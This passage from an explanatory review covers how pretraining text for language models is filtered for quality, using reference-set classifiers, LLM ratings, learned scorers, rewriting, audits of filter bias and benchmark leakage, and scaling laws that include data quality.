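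Li and colleagues compared classifiers with other kinds of score on equal terms. These are some of their results for models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter applied after the rules | Basis of the score | DCLM score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 |
| PageRank | How likely other pages are to link to the page | 26.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Reference set, compared through numerical summaries of meaning | 27.2 |
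| AskLLM | A language model's opinion of whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | A small model of Wikipedia, books and scientific papers | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | Reference set, compared through words and word pairs | 30.2 |

The best-performing classifier in the table, fastText, is also the simplest and runs on ordinary processors. Li and colleagues say they could not properly study how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

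The choice of reference set had a larger effect than the choice of method. For models with 6.9 billion parameters and a cut-off at the top 10% of pages, a reference set like GPT-3's gave a DCLM score of 37.5, Wikipedia alone 35.7, and a public imitation of WebText 34.7. RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset made with similar rules but no classifier, had scored 36.9 at the same scale, so the Wikipedia and WebText classifiers may well have been worse than none. The best reference set, which scored 41.0, combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, with popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It may have worked partly because most benchmarks also consist of questions. Copied test questions probably did not contribute, since scores did not fall when Li and colleagues removed passages that matched two of the main benchmarks.

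Looser cut-offs scored lower, at 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The strict cut-off produced DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens that became a standard point of comparison. Replacing a third of the training text with sources traditionally considered good (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers) raised the score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered that of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9.

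In a longer run with added code and mathematics, a model with about 7 billion parameters scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. This comparison is not controlled, because the two models differ in more than their data.

### Ratings from a language model

For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues replaced the reference set with a written description of what they wanted. They asked the language model Llama 3 70B to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

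Rating all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken far too much computation. Instead, the FineWeb team trained a small model to predict the ratings from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Running this model over all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. Stricter and looser thresholds gave a worse balance between performance on knowledge tests and on other benchmarks.

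After 350 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the model trained on FineWeb. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance rose by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The filter also increased the share of data about education, history and politics, and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. FineWeb-Edu models were better at predicting Wikipedia, scientific papers and code, while FineWeb models were better at predicting the broad web and social media.

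In Li and colleagues' own runs with about 7 billion parameters and 280 billion tokens, models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3% on MMLU and those trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8%. On this test, which consists of exam questions, selecting text that resembles questions and answers (DCLM-Baseline) worked better than selecting text for its educational value (FineWeb-Edu).

### Scores learned from an effect on a model

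All the scores so far are based on someone's idea of what good text looks like. A more direct approach is to measure how training on a page affects a model and learn the score from that.

The theoretical starting point is influence, an estimate of how training on one document would change the loss on a chosen set of target text. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small step of size η, the change in the target loss is approximately

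−η × (gradient of the target loss · gradient of the document's loss)

where the dot stands for the scalar product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the document helps, and if they point in opposite directions, it hurts. Computing this for billions of documents is very expensive, so in practice researchers often train a cheaper scorer to predict the effect.

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues built such a scorer at Google DeepMind (*DataRater*, 2025). In each round, it scores every document in a batch, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model trains for two steps with those weights and is then tested on held-out text. Because every operation is differentiable, they can calculate how a small change in the scorer would have changed the test loss, and adjust the scorer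 to lower it. They used eight language models with 400 million parameters each and a scorer with 50 million.

The scorer learned to give low scores to garbled characters, scanning errors, tables of numbers, private encryption keys and text in languages other than English. The best share to discard was 75% for the Pile, 50% for an uncleaned version of C4 and only 10% for C4 itself. A model with a billion parameters matched unfiltered training with up to 46.6% less compute on the messier datasets, but gained little on C4. Training the scorer takes about 58% of the compute of one such model, so filtering saves compute overall only if the scorer is used for at least two models. The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the scorer learned which pages help a model predict text like the rest of that dataset, whatever its quality.

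Filters can also select individual tokens. Rho-1, which Lin, Gou and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with a reference model trained on curated text. During the main training, it compares the new model's loss on each token with the reference model's, and trains only on tokens where the new model's loss is much higher. Suppose one token has a loss of 0.1 in both models, another has 7.0 in the new model and 6.9 in the reference model, and a third has 3.0 in the new model and 1.0 in the reference model. The new model already predicts the first token well, and the second is probably unpredictable noise, so the method trains only on the third. It can therefore use the good parts of a mediocre page, but the choice of curated text still determines which parts count as good.

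Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, applied measured effect to the choice of reference set. They took a model that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, continued for another 10 billion with the candidate text making up 30% of the mixture, and looked at the change in benchmark scores. One such test costs 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens. Text that passed the test became the reference set for a fastText classifier, which then filtered FineWeb down to about a trillion tokens. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each dataset:

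| Benchmark | What it tests | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 22.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation of a passage | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
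| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 39.0 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Average | | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

The gains are narrower than the averages suggest. The two ARC tests account for 20.2 of the 20.5 points that FineWeb-Edu gained in total, and its other gains and losses almost cancel out. The designers wrote the rating prompt to select for school-level knowledge, and ARC consists of school science, so the filter mostly improved what they meant it to improve. Ultra-FineWeb's gains are a little broader, but ARC still accounts for two thirds of them.

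### Newer tests and other languages

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to do without the small imitation model. The method groups similar texts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, forming a tree. It starts at the top of the tree and has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate a sample of 100 texts from each cluster. It keeps the whole cluster if the average rating is high and discards it if the average is low. If the average is in between, it splits the cluster into its branches and repeats the procedure on them. Gemini rated fewer than 10% of the texts.

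A theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average quality of the kept text falls short of the chosen threshold by at most √(ln(1.3K/δ)/n), where n is the number of ratings per cluster and K is the number of final clusters. For 100 ratings per cluster, 1,000 clusters and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is too loose to be of much practical use, so the method has to be judged by its experimental results.

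Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models of Google's Gemma 3 design, with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 172 billion tokens each. Filtering improved scores on eight benchmarks by an average of 1 to 5% in relative terms. For the largest model trained on FineWeb, the simple average rose from 48.8% without a filter to 50.2% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 50.8% with the new method. More than half of the gain again came from ARC, and MMLU scores stayed within three points of the score expected from guessing. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison with FineWeb-Edu inconclusive because the two methods used ratings from different language models.

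Their results on C4 are harder to interpret. They count 173 billion tokens in C4, so selecting the best 172 billion removes almost nothing, yet the models trained on the filtered data still scored higher. Unless training repeated a smaller selection, something other than filtering must explain the difference, possibly chance. FineWeb is a more meaningful test because 172 billion tokens are only about 4% of the version they used.

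Filters also help by similar amounts in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues' Chinese models averaged 33.2% on two exam-style benchmarks when trained on unfiltered text, 34.6% with an educational filter and 35.2% with the team's own filter. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. In Chinese, average accuracy was 40.2% without a filter, 41.9% with a classifier trained on Chinese alone and 42.4% with one trained on many languages. The corresponding Spanish figures were 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.6%.

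A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples selected French text that produced models with higher average accuracy than the text a French classifier selected. Turki and colleagues suggest that quality may look similar across languages, but they acknowledge the classifiers might instead respond to shared formatting in the reference sets. Those sets contained questions from a multilingual MMLU and from an exam collection called INCLUDE, and the tests included versions of both, so some of the gain may come from selecting text that resembles the tests. This can't explain all of the gain, because one of the largest improvements in Chinese was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

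### Benchmarks, budgets and the size of the pool

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which deliberately selects pretraining data that resembles chosen benchmarks. BETR compares 10 million web pages with practice questions from those benchmarks and scores each page by its closest match. A fastText classifier then extends the scores to the whole pool. When BETR targeted ten common benchmarks, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 1.8 times as much compute to match the results of models trained on BETR's selection, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much.

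The experimenters then tested the models on 39 other tasks. With 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the BETR model scored 66.5 on the ten targeted benchmarks, against 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline, but 44.2 on the other tasks, against 46.3. A version of BETR that targeted the 39 other tasks scored 65.0 on the ten benchmarks and 46.4 on the 39 tasks. The ten benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense and language understanding, and researchers who study filters routinely use most of them. A filter that does well on them may therefore be well adapted to them but no better in general. The same concern applies to DCLM-Baseline, because its creators also tried reference sets until the scores improved.

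The benefit also varies greatly between tasks. On another pool, BETR reduced compute by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which fits the pattern in Wang and colleagues' table. Selection probably helps more when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular pages, as school science is, than when a model can learn the skill from almost any text.

The best filter can change with the amount of training compute. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on HellaSwag than models trained on FineWeb after 8 billion tokens, but lower after 380 billion. In the BETR experiments, the best share of the data to keep grew with compute, from the top 3% at 10^20 operations to about the top 30% at 10^23.

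Small comparisons also don't show that strict filters can leave too little text for large training runs. Researchers training on 28 billion tokens can discard 90% of a pool and still have plenty left. But the best tenth of Nemotron-CC, a large web dataset from Nvidia, is only about 630 billion tokens, and developers train many released models on over 15 trillion. At that scale, a developer with a strict filter has to repeat the same pages many times or lower the standard.

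### Rewriting weak pages

Developers can also get more good text from the same pool by having a language model rewrite pages instead of discarding them. For Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, a model rewrote the lowest-rated pages once and the highest-rated ones in five styles, which produced 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens. In the BETR experiments, a model trained on Nemotron-CC without further filtering averaged 64.9 on the ten common benchmarks, against 63.3 for one trained on unfiltered text from the DCLM pool. Rewriting may explain only part of the difference, because the makers of the two pools also removed duplicates differently, and the usual search for leaked test questions can't find reworded ones.

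Gold and colleagues isolated the effect better in their German project. They trained a scorer on 0-to-5 ratings from a Mistral model, much as Penedo and colleagues did for English, and compared cut-offs by training on 20 billion tokens for each. Pages scoring at least 1 were no better than unselected pages, pages scoring at least 2 were better, and raising the cut-off to 3 brought no further gain. They then took pages that scored between 1.5 and 2, just below the cut-off of 2, and had Qwen3-8B rewrite each one as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post. The rewriting reduced 84 billion tokens to 73 billion, probably by dropping repetition and small talk.

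A model trained only on the rewritten pages did as well on German versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU as the models trained on pages that had passed the filter with a score of 2 or 3. Rewriting is therefore useful for a language with less web text than English, because it recovers pages that a filter would have discarded. Some of the improvement may come from Qwen, which can add facts and explanations from its own much larger training but can also introduce mistakes.

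## Audits: do quality scores measure quality?

Training comparisons show that a filter can raise benchmark scores, but not why. The pages it keeps might be better, or they might only look like exam material. Several research groups have therefore studied the quality scores themselves, both from classifiers that compare pages with a reference set and from classifiers that imitate a language model's ratings.

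### What an ideal classifier ranks

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect reference-set classifier would not find more text like the reference set, although developers often describe it as a way to do so.

Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set (HQ for "high quality"), and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the pool (LQ for "low quality"). If the classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each, the best possible estimate of the probability that x came from the reference set is

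s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives s = r/(r + 1), where r is the ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). The score rises with r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. A document can score well because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the pool.

Here is an invented example with two documents:

| | Document A | Document B |
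|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference set | 8 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Probability under the pool | 4 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| Ratio r | 2 | 6 |
| Score s | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Document A is more than twice as likely as B under the reference set, but it ranks lower because it is also common in the pool.

Documents that pass the cut-off keep the relative proportions they had in the pool. With a cut-off at r = 1.5, both documents pass, and A is eight times as common as B in the filtered text. With a cut-off at r = 5, the filter removes A, although A is more typical of the reference set than B. A strict filter can therefore make the training text less like the reference set that developers wanted it to resemble.

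### Better benchmarks, worse predictions

To test this in practice, Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens each. They varied the reference set and the share of the pool that the filter kept, always leaving enough text to avoid repeating any during training. Accuracy on ARC-Easy mostly rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

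They also measured each model's loss on the reference set, where a lower loss means better prediction. With four of the five reference sets, the loss fell at first as the filter removed more of the pool, then rose. For two of these, OpenOrca (instructions with model-written answers) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Accuracy and loss both kept improving as the filter became stricter only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

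In theory, the loss on the reference set equals that set's own entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference set and the filtered text. Filtering cannot change the entropy, so a rising loss means that the filtered text has become less like the reference set. This is exact only for a model that perfectly reproduces the distribution of its training data, which a small model does not, but the pattern matches what the ratio predicts.

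The team next looked at which parts of the reference set the models predicted badly. They sorted KnowledgePile's documents into ten equal groups by the classifier's score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The U-shape is the average of these opposite trends. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set along with the pool, because reference documents that resemble ordinary web text also get low scores.

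Fine-tuning on the top decile of KnowledgePile seems to help on benchmarks. It raised the ARC-Easy accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole dataset did not. The top deciles were also the closest to ARC-Easy in embedding space.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such a filter helps mainly by removing bad text, and that it does not find text like the reference set. The second claim is well supported, but the first fits loose filtering better than strict filtering. Most of the junk should be gone well before a filter keeps only the top few per cent of a pool, yet accuracy on ARC-Easy generally kept rising as filtering became stricter. At that point the filter is probably selecting text that suits the test. The team's other results support this interpretation, since no reference set was best on every task and each favoured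 particular benchmarks.

Importance sampling, by comparison, resamples the pool so that its mix of topics matches the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on ARC-Easy than models trained on the classifier's selection. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, importance sampling did better on both measures. Imitating a reference set works better when the set consists of the task itself than when it is just a collection that seems good.

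The team also reports that filtered text can beat the reference set even when the reference set is large enough to train on. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, then used that selection as a new reference set to filter for the top 1%. Models trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for models trained on the 20%. But the new reference set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the result mostly repeats the finding that a stricter filter raises accuracy. It does not show that web pages can beat a large, carefully edited collection.

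One of the classifiers had also learned to give short pages higher scores, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages. Selecting OpenOrca documents by length did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the team also matched the lengths of the pool documents used to train the classifier. A classifier can use any difference between its two training sets, whether or not the difference has anything to do with quality.

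### The data-conditioning test

If benchmarks reward resemblance and the reference set is a poor target, researchers need some other test of whether a score tracks quality. Nait Saada and colleagues propose one that they call data-conditioning. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if

loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

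A model usually learns to predict one kind of text best by training on that kind, and with perfect training no other data could do better. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, so clean text can sometimes prepare a model better even for predicting dirty text, because it more quickly teaches the patterns the two share. When that happens, a developer with enough clean text has no reason to use the dirty text.

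To check that the test works, the team made a series of increasingly damaged datasets from web text by shuffling the tokens in a growing share of the documents. They trained a model on each dataset and tested every model on all of them. Models trained on less damaged text mostly did better on the more damaged text than models trained on it directly. The main exception was the model trained on no shuffled documents. The ordering mostly held when the team repeated the experiment with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and extrapolated with fitted scaling laws, although the effect shrank with more training data.

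When the team divided the pool into bands by the classifier's scores, using OpenOrca as the reference set, training on higher bands did not generally help with lower ones. The best-conditioned bands were in the middle. A model trained on average-scoring text could predict the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% itself, possibly because average-scoring text is more varied.

This is strong evidence that the scores do not form a single scale from dirty to clean, but the test is demanding. A shuffled document is a damaged copy of ordinary text, so a model can learn nearly everything about it from ordinary text. Low-scoring web pages also differ from high-scoring ones in subject and style. There is little reason to expect a model trained on science lessons to predict shop listings well, even if the lessons are better training data for most purposes.

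### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

The ratio argument applies only to classifiers with a reference set. FineWeb-Edu's classifier instead imitates a language model's ratings of educational value, so it could in principle respond to content and ignore style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this by instructing the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to restructure 100,000 random FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles while preserving their information. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

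| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rephrased | Pages newly passing a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu and about 7% for the Mixtral classifier. Either number is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1% of the pages because of the rewriting.

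Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Rephrasing the pages raised the average score in every area. Subjects such as science scored much higher than others before rephrasing, so keeping only pages above a fixed score also changes the mix of topics.

Some of the higher scores may be deserved. A language model that restructures a messy page will often remove clutter and make the explanation easier to follow, and Gold and colleagues' rewritten German pages made good training text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the two versions, so they can't tell a real improvement from a change of tone. But their experiment shows that presentation can decide whether a page passes, and they warn that people trying to plant text in training data could exploit this.

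The language model's ratings, which the classifier imitates, may also be too generous. Three master's students each rated 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower on the five-point scale. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores changed most after rephrasing, then balanced them across the range of the language model's ratings.

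### When a filter is too strict

Researchers had noticed the limits of quality scores before these audits. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI filtered text with a copy of GPT-3's filter at different levels of strictness, then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of the text that each setting kept. The loosest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. For almost all tasks, the strictest setting was not the best.

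Gao suspected that Goodhart's law applied and checked what the filter was removing. If the classifier, trained on Reddit-linked pages, recognised good writing in general, a stricter filter should have raised the share of text resembling books, because junk pages don't resemble books. Instead, the share stayed roughly constant until the filter had discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Accuracy also dropped on LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels, and PubmedQA, which uses biomedical questions, though somewhat later than the matching kind of text began to disappear.

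The error bars in this study cover variation between test questions, not between training runs, and the study used only one classifier. Its result also appears to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who got their best scores by keeping only the top 10% of pages. The reference sets and tests differ enough to explain this. Li and colleagues' reference set suited their exam-style benchmarks, while Gao's tests included novels and medicine, which popular web pages represent poorly. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a rule for predicting the best cut-off from training compute and found no clear trend.

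### Whose writing scores well

If a score measures resemblance to a reference set, people whose writing resembles that set should score higher. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

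Each of these effects was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, and so was an urban population share 14 percentage points larger. Together, the characteristics of schools and their surroundings explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

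The same team compared the filter with other ways of judging text. Scores for articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's score correlated only weakly with the examiners' grade (0.12) and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The filter evidently responded to genre and topic, so a false news report in a professional style could pass as easily as a true one.

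*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, also found that topic had the most influence on what filters kept. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made each site, then ran ten common quality and language filters on the sites' other pages. When a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept the top 10% of all pages, it kept 32% of those from news and media sites. When it removed the bottom 10%, it removed 20% of those from estate agents.

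Some social patterns were weaker than critics might expect, or the reverse of what they might expect. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored only slightly lower, and a country's scores had no significant relationship to its economic output. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, partly because many organisations were shops with short, repetitive listings. The clearest geographical effect came from software that identifies English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as a page from northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed languages, while others were in English but contained unfamiliar names.

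The evidence on dialect is more worrying. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets.

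An automatic detector found the dialect in about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, so the educational filter reduced its share by a factor of roughly 30. The detector is unreliable, since native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts it had picked out of C4. The exact shares are doubtful, but detection errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

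Filters for harmful content, which developers often run alongside quality filters, have a related problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. The word blocklist used to build C4 accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, although the researchers deliberately included many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed.

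### Why an imperfect score can still help

A quality score can be wrong about many pages and still improve the training text as a whole, so these errors don't mean that developers should stop filtering. Suppose that 20% of a pool is useful, and that a filter passes 40% of the useful pages and 5% of the others. The filter discards 60% of the useful pages, and a third of the pages it keeps are not useful, but it raises the useful share from 20% to 67%.

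Quality scores do seem to track quality roughly. Turki and colleagues read the 25 highest- and lowest-scoring samples for their multilingual classifiers. The top samples were well structured and informative, and the bottom ones were poorly written or uninformative. Errors are easier to find between these extremes. *propella-1* (2026), which introduces small models that label a page on many properties, examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC. Higher tiers had better content on average, but the "high" tier still included advertising, thin text and incomplete pages. Another language model supplied the standard for these labels, so the two may share some mistakes.

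Combining quality scores can reduce the damage from any one of them. The *Nemotron-CC* paper (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one snapshot of Common Crawl. Only 368 websites were among the top 1,000 contributors to both classifiers' selections. To build the Nemotron-CC dataset, Nvidia's developers combined several classifiers so that a good page missed by one could still be selected by another.

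The best evidence that imperfect quality scores are useful comes from training models on the text they select. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to over 100 languages. They translated about 5 million web documents into English, scored the translations with the English classifiers, and trained a small model to predict those scores from the original text. They then compared billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each. Models trained on the top-scoring 10% of pages clearly beat models trained on unfiltered text, even when the adapted classifier had learned only from English pages.

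The adapted filters applied English standards to other languages, but they did not lower scores on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. These tests don't measure how well a model understands the way people in a region write, so the concern about dialects remains. A single cut-off for all languages would be riskier, because *propella-1* found that the same processing steps left very different mixes of content in six European languages. Sabolčec and colleagues avoided a single cut-off by taking the top 10% within each language.

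Strict filtering can also help when text is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, at every model size and token budget tested, German models did better after several passes through a small, highly rated selection than after one pass through a larger, less filtered one.

These gains depend on what the benchmarks measure. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models trained on text filtered for linguistic quality. Their benchmark scores were disappointing, although the paper lists several possible causes besides the filtering. It also reports that some quality filters raise the share of leaked test questions in the training text. If a filter keeps 5% of a pool, including a page with a leaked question, that question's share of the text becomes 20 times as large.

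Such leaks may have only a modest effect on scores. On HellaSwag questions taken from the how-to site WikiHow, the open model OLMo-2-1B scored 76.7% where the text also appeared in its training data and 72.4% overall. Several other models also did one to three points better on the same questions than overall, which suggests that some of the questions were easier.

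## Scaling laws fitted with data quality included

Researchers disagree about how strictly to filter training data, partly because each comparison uses one model size and one number of tokens. A scaling law could make the results more general. To fit one, researchers train many models on datasets of differing quality, fit a single formula to all the results, and use it to predict which dataset would work best at sizes nobody has tried. They don't agree on where quality belongs in the Chinchilla formula.

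### When good data wears out

The claim that the best filter depends on compute comes from work on images. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, on a pool of 128 million captioned pictures from the web. They began with a filter modelled on the one used to create LAION, a popular public image dataset. It keeps the roughly 10% of picture-caption pairs that match best according to an existing CLIP model.

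When training covered 128 million examples, the filtered data beat the raw pool by 7.5 points of accuracy, averaged over 18 image tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the raw pool produced better models. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each example about 35 times, compared with 3.5 times for the raw pool.

To explain this, Goyal and colleagues start from a simple scaling law for a model of fixed size:

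y = a × n^b + d

Here y is the model's error, n is the number of examples seen, a is a constant, and d is the error that would remain after unlimited training. The exponent b is negative and measures how useful the data are. The researchers ranked the pool by how well each caption matches its picture after masking any writing in the picture. The exponent was −0.18 for the top 10% of the pool and −0.10 for the examples ranked between 30% and 40%. Doubling the number of fresh examples therefore reduces the error above d by 12% with the best data and 7% with the weaker data.

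Usefulness also decays with repetition. On pass k + 1 through the same data, the exponent becomes

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of passes after which the exponent has halved. With an invented half-life of four passes, the best data would have exponents of −0.18, −0.15, −0.13, −0.11 and −0.09 on the first five passes. On the fifth pass they would be less useful than the weaker data on the first. In the fitted curves, the crossing also came after the fourth pass.

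For a mixture of several bands of data, the law averages their exponents and lengthens their half-lives in proportion to the number of bands. Goyal and colleagues could therefore predict results for mixtures by training only on the separate bands. They predicted that the top 10% of the data would work best for up to 100 million examples, the top 20% from 100 million to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Training runs matched these predictions at both ends of the range, with the top 10% best at 32 million examples and the top 30% at 640 million. The law also closely predicted the errors of models that another group had trained on up to 34 billion examples.

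This is strong evidence for image models, but the numbers may not apply to text models. CLIP compares each picture with the captions of other examples, so a larger pool supplies many more comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossing might come much later in such a pool. Their law also leaves out model size, which *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) treats as critical for language models.

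In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift with text. They used the DCLM classifier to select the best 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of a small pool and mixed each selection with plentiful unfiltered text. The top 1% held only 26 million tokens. For roughly the first 5 billion training tokens, the top 5% gave the lowest loss, and after that the top 10% did. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. They measured this loss on the classifier's own reference set, so the top 1% did worse than the top 10% even on text that the classifier should favour.

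Repetition may not be the only reason for such shifts. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that in its BETR experiments, the best share of the pool to keep grew with compute even though the models saw each document only once. One explanation is that larger models can learn more from varied, noisy text. Nait Saada and colleagues, who found no clear trend in their own runs, suspect that the BETR result depends on extrapolation. The case for looser filters at larger compute budgets is therefore much stronger when good text runs out.

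### Quality as a discount on tokens

A simple way to add quality to the formula is to count poor data as less data. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, the Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, and later laws for repeated text replaced D with a smaller number of "effective" tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues apply the same idea to quality:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

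Q is the quality of the dataset, from just above 0 to 1. At Q = 1 the formula is the same as Chinchilla's. As Q falls, the data term grows, and the exponent γ determines how quickly.

The paper proposes two ways to estimate data quality, Q. The simpler one subtracts the share of corrupted data from 1. The more general one adds up measured flaws, such as noise, narrow coverage, repetition and synthetic text, into a deficiency Δ, and sets Q = e^(−Δ). A deficiency of 0.5 gives a Q of 0.61, and a deficiency of 2 gives 0.14. Someone has to choose how much each flaw counts, by judgement or from small trial runs, so the second estimate depends on what they consider quality to be.

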